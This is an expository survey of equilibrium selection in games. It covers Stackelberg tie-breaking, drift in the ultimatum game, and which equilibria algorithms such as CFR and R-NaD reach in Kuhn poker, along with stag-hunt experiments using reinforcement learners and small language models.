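In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it and chooses a best response. When the follower has several best responses, it picks the one the leader likes most in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the one the leader likes least in a weak one. The follower is thus friendly or antagonistic in the same sense as the players of the subtraction games.

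The leader can often get very close to the outcome of the strong version, even though that version sounds too optimistic. Suppose a museum has two rooms and one guard, who watches room 1 with probability p and room 2 otherwise. If the thief robs room 1 successfully, the thief gains 2 and the museum loses 9. If the thief robs room 2 successfully, the thief gains 1 and the museum loses 3. If the guard is in the room, neither gains or loses anything. The thief's average gain is 2(1 − p) from room 1 and p from room 2, so the rooms tie at p = 2/3. At that point the museum loses an average of 3 if the thief chooses room 1 and 2 if the thief chooses room 2. If the museum raises p to 0.67, room 2 becomes strictly better for the thief, and the museum loses an average of 2.01, compared with 2 in the strong equilibrium.

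This works if the response the leader wants is the only best response to some leader policy. The leader can then break the tie by mixing a little of that policy into its own, which lowers its payoff only very slightly. When the payoffs contain no exact coincidences, such a policy exists for every response that is a best response to at least one policy.

In the toy game with a partner, the partner is the leader, and left and centre happen to tie for the chooser however often the partner joins. The strong equilibrium is "join, left" and the weak one is "stay out, centre". The partner can't move from the weak equilibrium to the strong one by changing its policy slightly. It would have to change the chooser's payoffs.

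Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) include such special cases in their analysis of two-player games, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. They prove that leading is an advantage in the sense that, as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs.

Small mistakes can turn a favourable tie into an unfavourable one. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) discusses earlier work on games in which players make mistakes with a small probability that shrinks to zero. Whatever the pattern of mistakes, the limit is still a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game, but it need not be a strong one. Suppose a follower has two equally good replies when the leader plays up, but strictly prefers the one that harms the leader when the leader plays down. If the leader sometimes plays down by mistake, however rarely, the harmful reply becomes the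 follower's only best response. A leader who counted on the follower to break the tie in the leader's favour may then have to abandon up.

With several followers, the tie may be between equilibria of the game they play among themselves. Coniglio (2018) distinguishes an optimistic case, where they play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, from a pessimistic one, where they play the worst. A slight change in the leader's policy may not move them to a different equilibrium, even if no payoffs happen to be equal. If an opera house is the leader and the couple from the earlier example are the followers, a small discount won't bring them to the opera, because going to the football together remains a strict equilibrium.

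### Drift in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers next to nothing. In laboratory experiments, proposers usually offer much more, and responders often reject low offers.

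Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) explain this in *Learning to be imperfect* with a learning process in which a little noise always remains. For example, in a simplified game with four coins, the proposer offers either two coins, which responders always accept, or one. Let y be the share of responders who would reject one coin. Offering one coin earns the proposer 3(1 − y) coins on average, so offering two is better when y is above one third.

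Suppose y starts above one third and strategies spread in proportion to how much better they do than average. Proposers learn to offer two coins. Responders who would accept one coin do better than those who would reject it, but only when somebody offers one coin. Such offers become rare, so responders face less and less pressure to stop rejecting them.

Now let newcomers replace a small fraction of the players in each role at a constant rate, and let them choose between the two strategies by tossing a coin. This is the drift. If the replacement rates are d for proposers and D for responders, and z is the share of proposers who offer one coin, then while z is small

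dz/dt ≈ d/2 − (3y − 1)z,

dy/dt ≈ D(1/2 − y) − y(1 − y)z.

In the first equation, z settles at d/(2(3y − 1)). Low offers therefore occur only about as often as drift produces them, and in the second equation the pressure on responders is no stronger than the drift. Halving both D and d slows everything down but leaves the resting value of y the same, because that value depends on the ratio D/d.

Solving the two equations shows that proposers can keep offering two coins if D/d is above 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If the ratio is 10 and y starts high enough, y settles at about 47%, so nearly half the responders would still turn down a coin they would be better off taking. If the two rates are equal, the rejecters become rare and proposers learn to offer one coin.

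Gale and colleagues argue that the payoffs make responders noisier than proposers, and that learning therefore readily leads to Nash equilibria that aren't subgame-perfect. It is plausible that responders are noisier, since a responder who is wrong about rare offers loses very little, while a proposer who is wrong loses something in every game. In the four-coin game, though, responders would have to be more than slightly noisier. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* adds that equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilise, partly because proposers who keep more have more to lose by deviating.

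### Which small motive?

Results like these depend on which small motive the modeller assumes. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters. One ranks the candidates B, C, A, and the other three rank them C, B, A. Ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. If the voters slightly prefer to vote truthfully, the only pure equilibrium is a 3–1 win for C. If they slightly prefer to stay at home instead, the only pure equilibrium is one where B's supporter votes alone and B wins. None of C's supporters gains by turning out, because one vote for C would only create a tie, which B would win.

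When voters are lazy, the rule for what happens if nobody votes can affect who wins, even if somebody always votes in equilibrium. If the alphabetical rule makes A the winner when nobody votes, A can win in equilibrium only if everyone ranks A first. If an election without votes is instead invalid, and everyone regards that as the worst outcome, A is the only possible winner in equilibrium whenever at least one voter ranks A first. The tie-breaking rule also matters. *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections* (Bailey and Tovey, 2024) finds that a random draw limits the effects of manipulation better than a fixed order in plurality elections, but that the fixed order does better under majority judgment, another voting system.

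The exact form of the motive can matter just as much. Hernández and Solan replace the lexicographic preference for simple machines with a small cost per state and let players randomise over machines. As the cost goes to zero, every pair of averages inside the quadrilateral becomes an equilibrium payoff again. Their players save states by using some for several purposes, which leaves gaps in their ability to detect cheating. An opponent who doesn't know where the gaps are would need a bigger machine to find them, and the cost of the extra states makes that unprofitable. Under the lexicographic preference, an opponent would add any amount of memory for the slightest gain. Hernández and Solan add that both changes matter, because if players can't randomise, a small cost per state leads to the same two segments as before.

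*Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2017) examines whether Dutta and Sen's theorem holds under weaker standards of partial honesty, where a person may care about telling the truth only with regard to part of the group. In the committee example, only the supporters of c and d changed their preferences, so a supporter of a who wanted to be honest only about their own preferences would have no reason to abandon the shared lie.

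Some economists defend their chosen motive as realistic. Dutta and Sen cite evidence that people care about more than material gain, and their theorem needs only one honest person among three or more. Obraztsova and colleagues reason that working out a profitable lie takes effort, so voters who can't affect the result will tell the truth. This argument for truth bias isn't decisive, because going to vote takes effort too.

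Elkind and colleagues' systematic comparison offers a better defence for some conclusions, which hold under both motives and so don't require knowing which one real voters have. Under either motive and all three tie-breaking rules they study, a candidate whom everyone ranks last cannot win. When a random draw settles ties, the elections that can end in a tie are also the same for lazy and truth-biased voters.

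A designer of artificial agents can choose the small motive, which removes much of this uncertainty, but the motive may be too weak to outweigh noise in learning. Suppose the designer gives responders in the four-coin game a bonus of 0.01 coins for accepting a low offer. This raises the minimum ratio of drift rates at which two-coin offers can persist only from 5.83 to 5.89. If the actual ratio is 10, the bonus would have to exceed 0.7 coins, almost as much as the low offer, to eliminate the equilibrium in which responders reject low offers.

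## Which equilibrium standard algorithms pick in exactly solved games

Programs that solve games usually return one equilibrium, even when the game has infinitely many. Doing so selects an equilibrium, whether or not anyone intended it, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind many poker programs, as bypassing equilibrium selection. In three studies from 2026, Luis Leal examined which equilibrium several standard algorithms return in two-player zero-sum games small enough to work out every equilibrium exactly. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, so the payoffs give no basis for choosing among them.

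### Kuhn poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn) introduced the two-player game on which the three-player game described earlier is based. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king, and the ante and the bet are again one chip each. Player 1 checks or bets. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 calls or folds. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 checks or bets, and Player 1 then calls or folds if Player 2 bet.

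Neither player should ever fold a king or call with a jack. Player 2 has a single equilibrium policy, which bluffs with a jack a third of the time after a check and calls a bet with a queen a third of the time. Player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium policies, one for each value of b from 0 to 1/3. Player 1 bets a jack with probability b (a bluff), bets a king with probability 3b, and always checks a queen, then calls with probability b + 1/3 if Player 2 bets. Each of these policies loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

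With the jack, Player 1 does equally well on average by checking or betting. Checking always loses one chip. Betting loses two chips to a king and breaks even on average against a queen, winning one chip two thirds of the time and losing two the rest of the time. The queen and the king are equally likely, so betting also loses one chip on average.

But Player 1 can't break each of these ties independently. If Player 1 often bluffed with jacks and never bet kings, Player 2 would always call with a queen. Betting kings exactly three times as often as jacks makes calling and folding equally good for Player 2 with a queen.

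The ties also depend on the bet exactly equaling the ante. Kuhn found that if the bet is slightly smaller, Player 1 has only one equilibrium policy, which always bets the king and bluffs almost a third of the time. If the bet is slightly larger, Player 1 never bluffs.

Most of Leal's other games are payoff tables in which each player moves once. In one of them, Player 1 picks a row, Player 2 picks a column, and Player 2 pays Player 1 the amount shown:

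| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |
| Safe | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Player 2's only equilibrium policy is to play Left a third of the time, which makes every row worth 1/3. Player 1 must play Bottom twice as often as Top, but can play Safe with any probability. If c is the probability of Top, Player 1's equilibrium policies are (c, 2c, 1 − 3c) for any c from 0 to 1/3. The one with the highest entropy has c = 0.218 and plays Safe about 35% of the time.

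### Two families of algorithm

Regret-averaging algorithms play a game against themselves many times and return the average of the policies they used. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned so far than the policies actually played. CFR ignores actions with negative regret and plays each of the others with probability proportional to its regret.

In the game above, suppose both players begin by choosing evenly. Top earns 1, Bottom 0 and Safe 1/3, for an average of 4/9, so their regrets are 5/9, −4/9 and −1/9. Player 1 therefore plays only Top in the next round. Player 2 has switched to Right, so Top loses 1, while Bottom would have earned 1 and Safe 1/3. The total regrets are now 5/9, 14/9 and 11/9, and Player 1 next plays the three rows about 17%, 47% and 37% of the time. In games with several decisions, CFR updates regrets this way at every decision point, weighting them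 by how often chance and the opponent's moves lead there.

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every round so that an action that did badly early on can return sooner. It also gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy. In fictitious play, an older and simpler algorithm, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far, and the algorithm outputs the players' average strategies.

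Regularized self-play returns the last policy instead of an average. It penalises each player for departing from a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their version magnetic mirror descent and the reference policy the magnet. If x is an action's probability, q its current expected reward and ρ its probability under the reference policy, each update is

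log x(new) = k · (log x + ηq) + (1 − k) · log ρ + a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one, η is the step size and k = 1/(1 + αη). A larger α means a stronger pull towards the reference. If the reference never changes, the players settle at a compromise between playing well and staying close to it, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) avoids this by updating the reference. Once the players' policies settle, R-NaD makes them the new reference and repeats the process. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies. From a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time, the first player settles at 89.6% heads, and further rounds bring both players closer to 50%. The same method trained DeepNash, which won 84% of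 its 50 ranked Stratego matches against human players.

*NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet, but Yu, Liu and colleagues had already proved one in *NashPG* (2025) for a version that solves each round completely before changing the magnet. Their theorem shows that this version converges to a Nash equilibrium but does not identify which one. It also assumes that an equilibrium exists in the interior of the region where the distance measure is defined. With relative entropy, such an equilibrium must give every possible plan of play a positive probability. Kuhn poker has no equilibrium like this, because a player should never fold a king.

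### Where the algorithms ended up

Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran these algorithms on six games, starting from even policies. The table shows three of the games. The first is matching pennies with an added row that always pays zero.

| Game and quantity measured | Highest-entropy equilibrium | R-NaD | CFR | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with a safe row: probability of the safe row | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
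| Top, Bottom and Safe: probability of Top | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker: probability of bluffing | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.005 (not converged) | 0.068 | 0.203 |

R-NaD found the highest-entropy equilibrium in all five payoff-table games and came close in Kuhn poker. CFR and CFR+ found or nearly found it when the set of equilibria was symmetric, but not in the other games. Magnetic mirror descent with a weak, fixed magnet failed to converge in four of the six games.

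The payoffs explain R-NaD's result in the second game. Whatever Player 2 does, Safe earns exactly one third of Top's reward plus two thirds of Bottom's. Define

D = log(Safe) − ⅓ log(Top) − ⅔ log(Bottom),

where each name stands for that row's probability. In the update rule, the rewards and the constant cancel out of D, which leaves

D(new) = k · D + (1 − k) · D(reference).

An even policy has D = 0, so if the starting policy and the reference are both even, D stays at 0, even after the current policy becomes the reference. On the line of equilibria, D = 0 gives 1 − 3c = 1.587c, so c = 0.218. If R-NaD converges to an equilibrium here, it must be the one with c = 0.218, for much the same reason that natural policy gradient preserves the ratio between a single learner's tied actions.

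Leal then generated 180 random games, each with two ordinary rows and one to three safe rows. With a fixed step size, R-NaD failed to converge in about half of them, but it converged in all of them once its step size was adjusted to the size of the payoffs. CFR+ converged in 162. In those 162 games, R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium every time, with a median error of 0.0002, while CFR+ ended at a lower entropy in 94% of them.

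Once R-NaD converged, its perfect score was almost guaranteed, because every safe row in these games is a weighted average of the two ordinary rows, so the same calculation applies to all 180. The CFR+ result is more informative because no such calculation predicts it.

Leal conjectures that R-NaD always reaches the information projection of its initial reference onto the set of equilibria. If the reference is uniform, this is the highest-entropy equilibrium. Leal finds this unsurprising for payoff tables, since a vanishing entropy penalty is known to have the same effect in linear programming. The conjecture remains unproved for games with several decision points.

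### Why regret averaging drifts

Fictitious play avoids the safe rows because a weighted average of two rewards never exceeds the larger one, so Safe is a best response only when all three rows tie exactly. In another of Leal's games, two of Player 2's columns are identical, and fictitious play gave the first one all the probability that the two could have split. A rule that takes the first of several tied actions would produce this result.

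CFR's drift is harder to explain. An algorithm can drift without ignoring actions that have negative regret, although ignoring them could still contribute to CFR's drift. A common account says it is the cause, because it tends to make CFR drop some actions altogether. Leal tested this account with Hedge, which uses the same regrets but turns them into probabilities with a softmax, so that every action keeps some probability. Hedge drifted further than CFR. In the game with Top, Bottom and Safe, CFR ended at 0.293 and Hedge at 0.334, which is essentially the end of the line.

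Leal leaves the cause open, but in this game the quantity D explains Hedge's behaviour. Each individual policy that Hedge plays has D = 0, which makes the probability of Safe a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of Top and Bottom. For example, such a policy that plays Top about 99% of the time and Bottom 0.1% plays Safe only about 1% of the time. Safe therefore gets little probability as Hedge swings between Top and Bottom. Averaging the policies doesn't restore it, because the average of geometric means is never larger than the geometric mean of the averages. The averaged policy must therefore end at 0.218 or above, and wider swings push it higher. This does not explain CFR's drift, because CFR's individual policies do not keep D at 0.

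More training does not remove the drift. Between 2,000 and 200,000 rounds in this game, CFR+ moved from 0.272 to 0.283, which is further from the highest-entropy equilibrium, while its exploitability kept falling.

The evidence from Kuhn poker is much weaker. In *Preference-CFR*, Ju, Tellier and colleagues (2024) ran ordinary CFR from random starting policies, and it always converged to a bluffing probability of 0.2, almost exactly the highest-entropy value. Exploitability in their runs was below 0.001. Leal's runs reached only 0.04 for CFR and 0.01 for CFR+, in a game whose value is only −0.056, so they may have stopped too early. Leal did not repeat the Kuhn poker test with longer runs.

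### The gap in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, R-NaD bluffed with probability 0.180, while the conjecture predicts 0.201. Leal (2026) argues in *The Curvature Shadow* that this gap comes from the strength of the pull towards the reference and would disappear if the pull could be made weak enough.

Entropy changes little near its maximum. The policy at 0.180 has 99.7% of the highest possible entropy, a shortfall of only 0.00083. Near the peak, the gap in bluffing probability is about

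√(2 × entropy shortfall / curvature),

where the curvature measures how sharply entropy falls away from its peak. In Kuhn poker the curvature is 4.0, so the formula gives 0.0204, and the measured gap is 0.0205.

The formula is a standard approximation for any smooth curve near its peak, and both the gap and the shortfall are calculated from the same bluffing probability. They would fit wherever R-NaD ended up near the peak, whatever the reason, so the close fit is not the strong evidence against a built-in bias that Leal takes it to be.

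Weakening the pull gives better evidence. As its strength fell from 0.80 to 0.18, the gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.0115, and it shrank faster as the pull got weaker. R-NaD still converged at 0.15, where the gap was slightly larger, but began to cycle at 0.10. The gap would plausibly have gone to zero if R-NaD had remained stable, but the instability prevents a direct test.

It is also unclear what the target should be. The 0.201 target comes from weighting all twelve decision points in Kuhn poker equally. Weighting them by how often play reaches them, as in Müller and Cayci's theorem for a single learner, gives 0.216, which is further from the value R-NaD reached.

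### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference policy

Leal also ran R-NaD from ten random starting policies. It reached an exact equilibrium each time, with bluffing probabilities from 0.057 to 0.258. This raises the question of whether the starting policy or the reference determines the equilibrium, and whether a designer could choose one on purpose.

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal's third study, sets the reference to a chosen equilibrium and then runs R-NaD as usual. The average error of 0.007 mentioned earlier covers five games, with nine targets in each. A control in Kuhn poker separated the effect of the reference from that of the starting policy. Players who started at a bluffing probability of 0.05 with a reference of 0.30 ended at 0.300, and players who started at 0.30 with a reference of 0.05 ended at 0.050.

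The equation for D suggests why. Each update multiplies the starting policy's contribution by k, while the reference keeps adding its own. In Leal's second study, k is 2/3 and the reference first changes after 60 updates. By then, less than a ten-billionth of the starting policy's contribution is left.

Changing the reference frequently did not undo the choice of equilibrium either. In Kuhn poker, even when the reference changed every ten updates, a reference of 0.03 led to 0.069 and one of 0.30 led to 0.318.

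In the game with Top, Bottom and Safe, the method failed near the end of the line of equilibria. A target of 0.32 led to 0.186, and a target of 0.28 led to 0.196. Both results are exact equilibria, but not the intended ones. With exact updates, D would have kept the policy on the same side of 0.218 as its target. The study's program approximates each update with a few fitting steps, which probably caused the failure. In a related game with a two-dimensional set of equilibria, the median error was 0.0005, but the six targets nearest one boundary had an average error of 0.139.

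Failures can also be hard to notice. With the original step size, the policies in matching pennies with a safe row looked converged and were almost impossible to exploit, but different runs reached quite different equilibria. A smaller step size fixed this. Leal could detect the problem only because the correct answer was known.

If the reference is fixed and isn't itself an equilibrium, the players can't reach an equilibrium, because the penalty keeps pulling them away. Their exploitability was between 0.08 and 0.25, whereas it was typically close to zero when the reference started at an equilibrium and then moved. In Kuhn poker, weakening the penalty reduced exploitability from 0.25 to 0.085, but weakening it further made training unstable.

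The projection rule predicts the result only roughly when the initial reference is not an equilibrium. For one reference in Kuhn poker that tilted the policy towards safer actions, the rule predicted a bluffing probability of 0.029, but R-NaD ended at 0.115.

All three studies have the same author, and their largest game has twelve decision points. The programs calculated expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from play, and the neural networks in the third study had fewer than 800 parameters. The full set of equilibria of a game like Stratego is unknown, so nobody can check whether DeepNash follows the same rule.

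### What the choice is worth against different opponents

Every equilibrium policy for Player 1 in Kuhn poker loses 1/18 of a chip per hand against a best-responding opponent, so the choice among them doesn't affect the result. The choice also doesn't matter if Player 2 only bluffs with jacks or calls with queens too often or too rarely, because Player 1's equilibrium policies make Player 2 indifferent about those actions. It matters only if Player 2 makes a different kind of mistake, such as calling with a jack.

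The table gives Player 1's average winnings in chips per hand against two such opponents. One calls every bet, and the other always bets a queen after a check. Both otherwise play the equilibrium policy.

| Player 1's bluffing probability | Best-responding opponent | Opponent who calls every bet | Opponent who always bets a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0.111 |
| 0.068 (CFR+) | −0.056 | −0.022 | 0.077 |
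| 0.180 (R-NaD) | −0.056 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 1/3 | −0.056 | 0.111 | −0.056 |

An opponent who calls every bet loses more to Player 1's kings when Player 1 bluffs more, because Player 1 then also bets its kings more often. An opponent who always bets a queen loses an extra chip whenever Player 1 has checked a king, which happens more often when Player 1 bluffs less.

Leal tested the R-NaD and CFR+ policies against opponents who fold or call too much. R-NaD's did better against all of them, by up to 0.018 chips per hand, and Leal concludes that the highest-entropy equilibrium is the better hedge in Kuhn poker. But the table suggests that R-NaD's advantage came from bluffing more, not from its higher entropy. A policy that bluffs a third of the time would have done better still against an opponent who calls too much, and CFR+'s policy does better than R-NaD's against one who bets queens. In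 the payoff-table games Leal tested, neither algorithm's policy was better against every opponent.

### Regularization and secondary rewards

R-NaD adds its penalty to the reward. Each player loses an amount that depends on how much more likely its action was under its own policy than under the reference policy, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. If the reference policy is fixed, the penalty can shift the equilibrium, as the bonus for choosing heads did in matching pennies.

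An ordinary secondary reward depends only on the action or its outcome, but the penalty also depends on the probability with which the player chose the action. The penalty shrinks to zero as the reference approaches the policy. The players end at an equilibrium of the original game, but which equilibrium they reach still depends on the initial reference.

The two methods also tend to pick different equilibria. A small change in the payoffs often picks an extreme equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, making the bet slightly smaller leads to the most bluffing, and making it slightly larger leads to no bluffing. An even reference leads to a policy in between.

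A designer can get a particular equilibrium by using it as the reference, but has to know it beforehand. With a secondary reward, the designer only has to say what is desirable, and the learner has to find a policy that provides it.

Ju and colleagues added something closer to a secondary reward to CFR. Their program multiplies the regrets of preferred actions, such as raising, by a chosen factor. In Kuhn poker, this led to different equilibria. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, even a factor of 10 had no lasting effect, which suggests that the game has only one equilibrium. To change the style of play there, they had to add a tolerance that let the program give up some of its main reward.

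An aggressive program for two-player Texas hold'em, trained with such a tolerance, made a large opening raise 21% of the time, while the normal program never did. When it moved first against the normal program, it won 59 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, compared with 73 thousandths for the normal program in the same position.

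## Experiments with artificial agents in small games and gridworlds

Some experiments with artificial agents involve real ties. Others involve several strict equilibria, where a reward that only breaks ties has no effect.

### Guessing what opponents want in Spades

Sturtevant and Bowling tested programs for three-player Spades, a card game in which players first bid how many tricks (rounds in which each player plays one card) they will win. A player who makes the bid scores ten points per trick bid, and a player who falls short loses the same amount. Each trick beyond the bid, or overtrick, adds one point, but every tenth overtrick subtracts 100. The game ends when a player reaches 300 points.

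It is safe to assume that opponents would rather make their bids than miss them. But an opponent who has already made its bid may want more tricks or may want to avoid them, and a program has to guess which. A coarse opponent model treats these outcomes as equal, while a precise one ranks them.

In the matches, a program that minimises overtricks played against one that maximises tricks and ignores the bid. Each program assumed, rightly or wrongly, that all its opponents were of one type. Each pairing played 600 games, covering all six ways to seat two types at a table of three. Equally strong programs would each win half the games.

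| Minimiser's model of its opponents | Maximiser's model of its opponents | Games won by the minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 59.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 53.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44.0% |
| Coarse | Right | 68.5% |
| Coarse | Wrong | 53.5% |

Avoiding overtricks is the better style under these rules, but a wrong guess about the opponents can cancel the advantage. With the coarse opponent model, the player minimising overtricks used soft-max-n, which keeps every outcome that an opponent's tie might lead to. This player did 15 and 9.5 points better than with the wrong precise model, and about six points worse than with the right one.

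In an example from the same paper, two players have each bid one trick, and the first chooses between two moves. After the risky move, the second player can take two tricks and leave the first with one, or take one and leave the first with none. After the safe move, the first player gets one trick whatever the second does. A program that assumes its opponent maximises tricks predicts one trick for itself from either move, so the moves tie. If it picks the risky move and the opponent is avoiding overtricks, it misses its bid. A program with the coarse model does not assume that the opponent either wants or avoids overtricks, so it can identify the safe move.

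The ties in this experiment exist only in the programs' models, since the opponents did care about overtricks. A program can learn some of these preferences by watching, and Sturtevant and Bowling's program could rule out a type for at least one opponent in about one hand in six. It could identify an opponent's type only by eliminating every other type on a list of candidates, because an indifferent opponent might make any of the same moves.

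Oddly, the table also shows that the maximiser won only 25.3% of its games when both models were right, but 41.0% when its own was wrong. Sturtevant and Bowling explain that the minimiser mispredicted the maximiser's play when the maximiser's model was wrong. A better model may also have helped the maximiser take more tricks, which often lost it points. The players could also see one another's cards. A third of each player's opponents were of its own type, so even a "right" model was wrong about them.

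### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a version in which each hunter earns 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3.

The stag hunt has two strict equilibria: both hunters hunt stag, or both hunt hare. A hunter who switches alone lowers their payoff from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. A bonus for hunting stag would have to be larger than 1 to eliminate the hare equilibrium.

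Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability p. Hunting stag is then worth 4p and hunting hare 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so stag is better when p is above one half. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, made the game riskier. Their lone stag hunter loses an amount L, from 5 to 100, and the other payoffs are the same. Hunting stag is then better only when

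p > (L + 1)/(L + 2),

which is 86% for L = 5 and 99% for L = 100.

If both hunters start below this threshold, policy gradient lowers both probabilities until they hunt only hare. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both are below the threshold with probability ((L + 1)/(L + 2))². The chance of learning to hunt stag is therefore at most 27% for L = 5 and 2% for L = 100. Tang and colleagues prove this bound. They also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, ten times per setting, and the agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium. A permanent bonus would have to exceed L + 1 to rule out hunting hare, which is 101 for L = 100.

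### Training in a different game first

Tang and colleagues address this problem by changing the rewards drastically but temporarily. Their method, reward randomization, trains pairs of agents in many copies of the game, each with random payoffs. It then tests every pair in the original game, keeps the best and, if necessary, trains that pair further on the original rewards.

For the stag hunt, they prove that if all four payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, N copies of the game produce at least one stag-hunting pair with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. With ten copies, that probability is at least 99.4%. Ten fresh starts in the original game with L = 100 would succeed at most 18% of the time.

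The method works because the stag equilibrium is strict. Once agents have learned to hunt stag under friendlier payoffs, each would earn less by switching alone when the original payoffs return. Unlike a tie-breaking bonus, the redrawn payoffs can reverse which action is better.

The same idea helped in gridworlds, which are small boards that agents cross one cell at a time. In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a board of 25 cells with two apples and a monster that moves towards the nearer agent. Each agent earns 5 points when they catch the monster together, loses 2 for meeting it alone, and earns 2 for an apple. Agents trained on these rewards earned less than they could have by cooperating. The experimenters drew new values for the three rewards from between −5 and 5, and agents learned to cooperate when, for example, apples were worthless and meeting the monster alone carried no penalty.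 After further training on the original rewards, these agents met first and then chased the monster side by side. Agents trained with six other methods, including several designed to encourage exploration, earned less.

One of these six gave both agents the sum of their rewards. Summing rewards would eliminate the hare equilibrium in Garcia Segura and colleagues' stag hunt, because a hunter who switched to stag would raise the sum from 2 to 3. In the version with L = 5, the same switch would lower the sum from 2 to −2, so the hare equilibrium would remain.

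Tang and colleagues also used a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can hunt more efficiently together, but the larger may eat the smaller. When losing mass carried no penalty, agents trained with reward randomization earned an average reward of 8.9, compared with 3.3 for the same number of agents trained in parallel on the original rewards. In the standard setting, the averages were 4.3 and 3.8.

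Each of these experiments was repeated only three times. In every experiment, each equilibrium the agents found gave both players the same payoff, so it was obvious which equilibrium to keep. For the couple choosing between the opera and the football, the method would find both outcomes, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

### Learners that take other learners into account

Opponent-aware methods change how an agent learns from its rewards without changing the rewards themselves. An ordinary policy gradient learner treats its partner as fixed, whereas an opponent-aware learner also considers how its current behaviour will affect what the partner learns next.

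The first stag hunt shows the difference. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two hunters choose stag. The first hunter's reward rises with x at the rate 2y − 1, so if both probabilities are 0.4, an ordinary learner lowers x, with a gradient of −0.2. But the second hunter's gradient is 2x − 1, which means that raising x makes the second hunter's next update more favourable to stag. The first hunter gains from that at the rate 2 + 2x. If the second hunter's learning rate is 0.1, this indirect effect adds

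0.1 × 2 × (2 + 2x) = 0.56

to the first hunter's gradient, which is more than enough to turn it positive. If both hunters always choose hare, however, the indirect effect is only 0.4 against a direct one of −1. Hunting hare therefore remains stable, but fewer starting points lead to it.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) compared learning methods on a grid of 441 starting policies for a stag hunt. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of them, and a method with opponent-aware corrections from 42.6%. The method also corrects for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning, but this made no difference in a separate test with 100 runs of each variant. Agents with only that correction cooperated 27% of the time, the same as ordinary learners, while agents with only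 the correction for their partner's learning cooperated 42% of the time. Making the correction for the partner's learning much stronger raised the share to 62.8%.

A permanent correction can pull agents slightly away from the equilibria of the original game, so Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend fading it out once the agents have started to cooperate. Fading it out didn't reduce cooperation in the stag hunt (42.5%, versus 41.25% with a permanent correction), as one would expect at a strict equilibrium. They don't give the game's payoffs, so it is hard to say how these percentages would change in a riskier version.

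Shcherbinin and colleagues got much weaker results with neural networks, and they call the signal fragile. In one kitchen task from the video game Overcooked, two cooks on opposite sides of a counter can make soup only by working together. Agents that used only the partner correction had the highest average score, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But the median score was zero for every method, and one of the 25 runs with the partner correction scored 117. Without that run, their average would have been about 0.09.

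### Language models in the stag hunt

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model, to play 20-round games of stag hunt. The prompt explained the game and gave the previous round's moves, and each model answered with a single letter. When both models learned independently with PPO, nine of ten runs settled on hare and one on stag, and the average reward was 1.30.

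The payoffs alone don't explain this result. The threshold in this version is exactly one half, so learners without memory, whose starting probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, would reach each equilibrium equally often. The models' initial tendencies probably mattered.

The same study offers some evidence for this from chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. It has two strict equilibria, one favouring each driver. In a test where the first driver received a fuller record of past moves, four of five runs ended with the second driver swerving. The experimenters then changed the letters the second driver used for its moves from S and G to N and M, which changed how the untrained model played. All five runs then ended with the first driver swerving.

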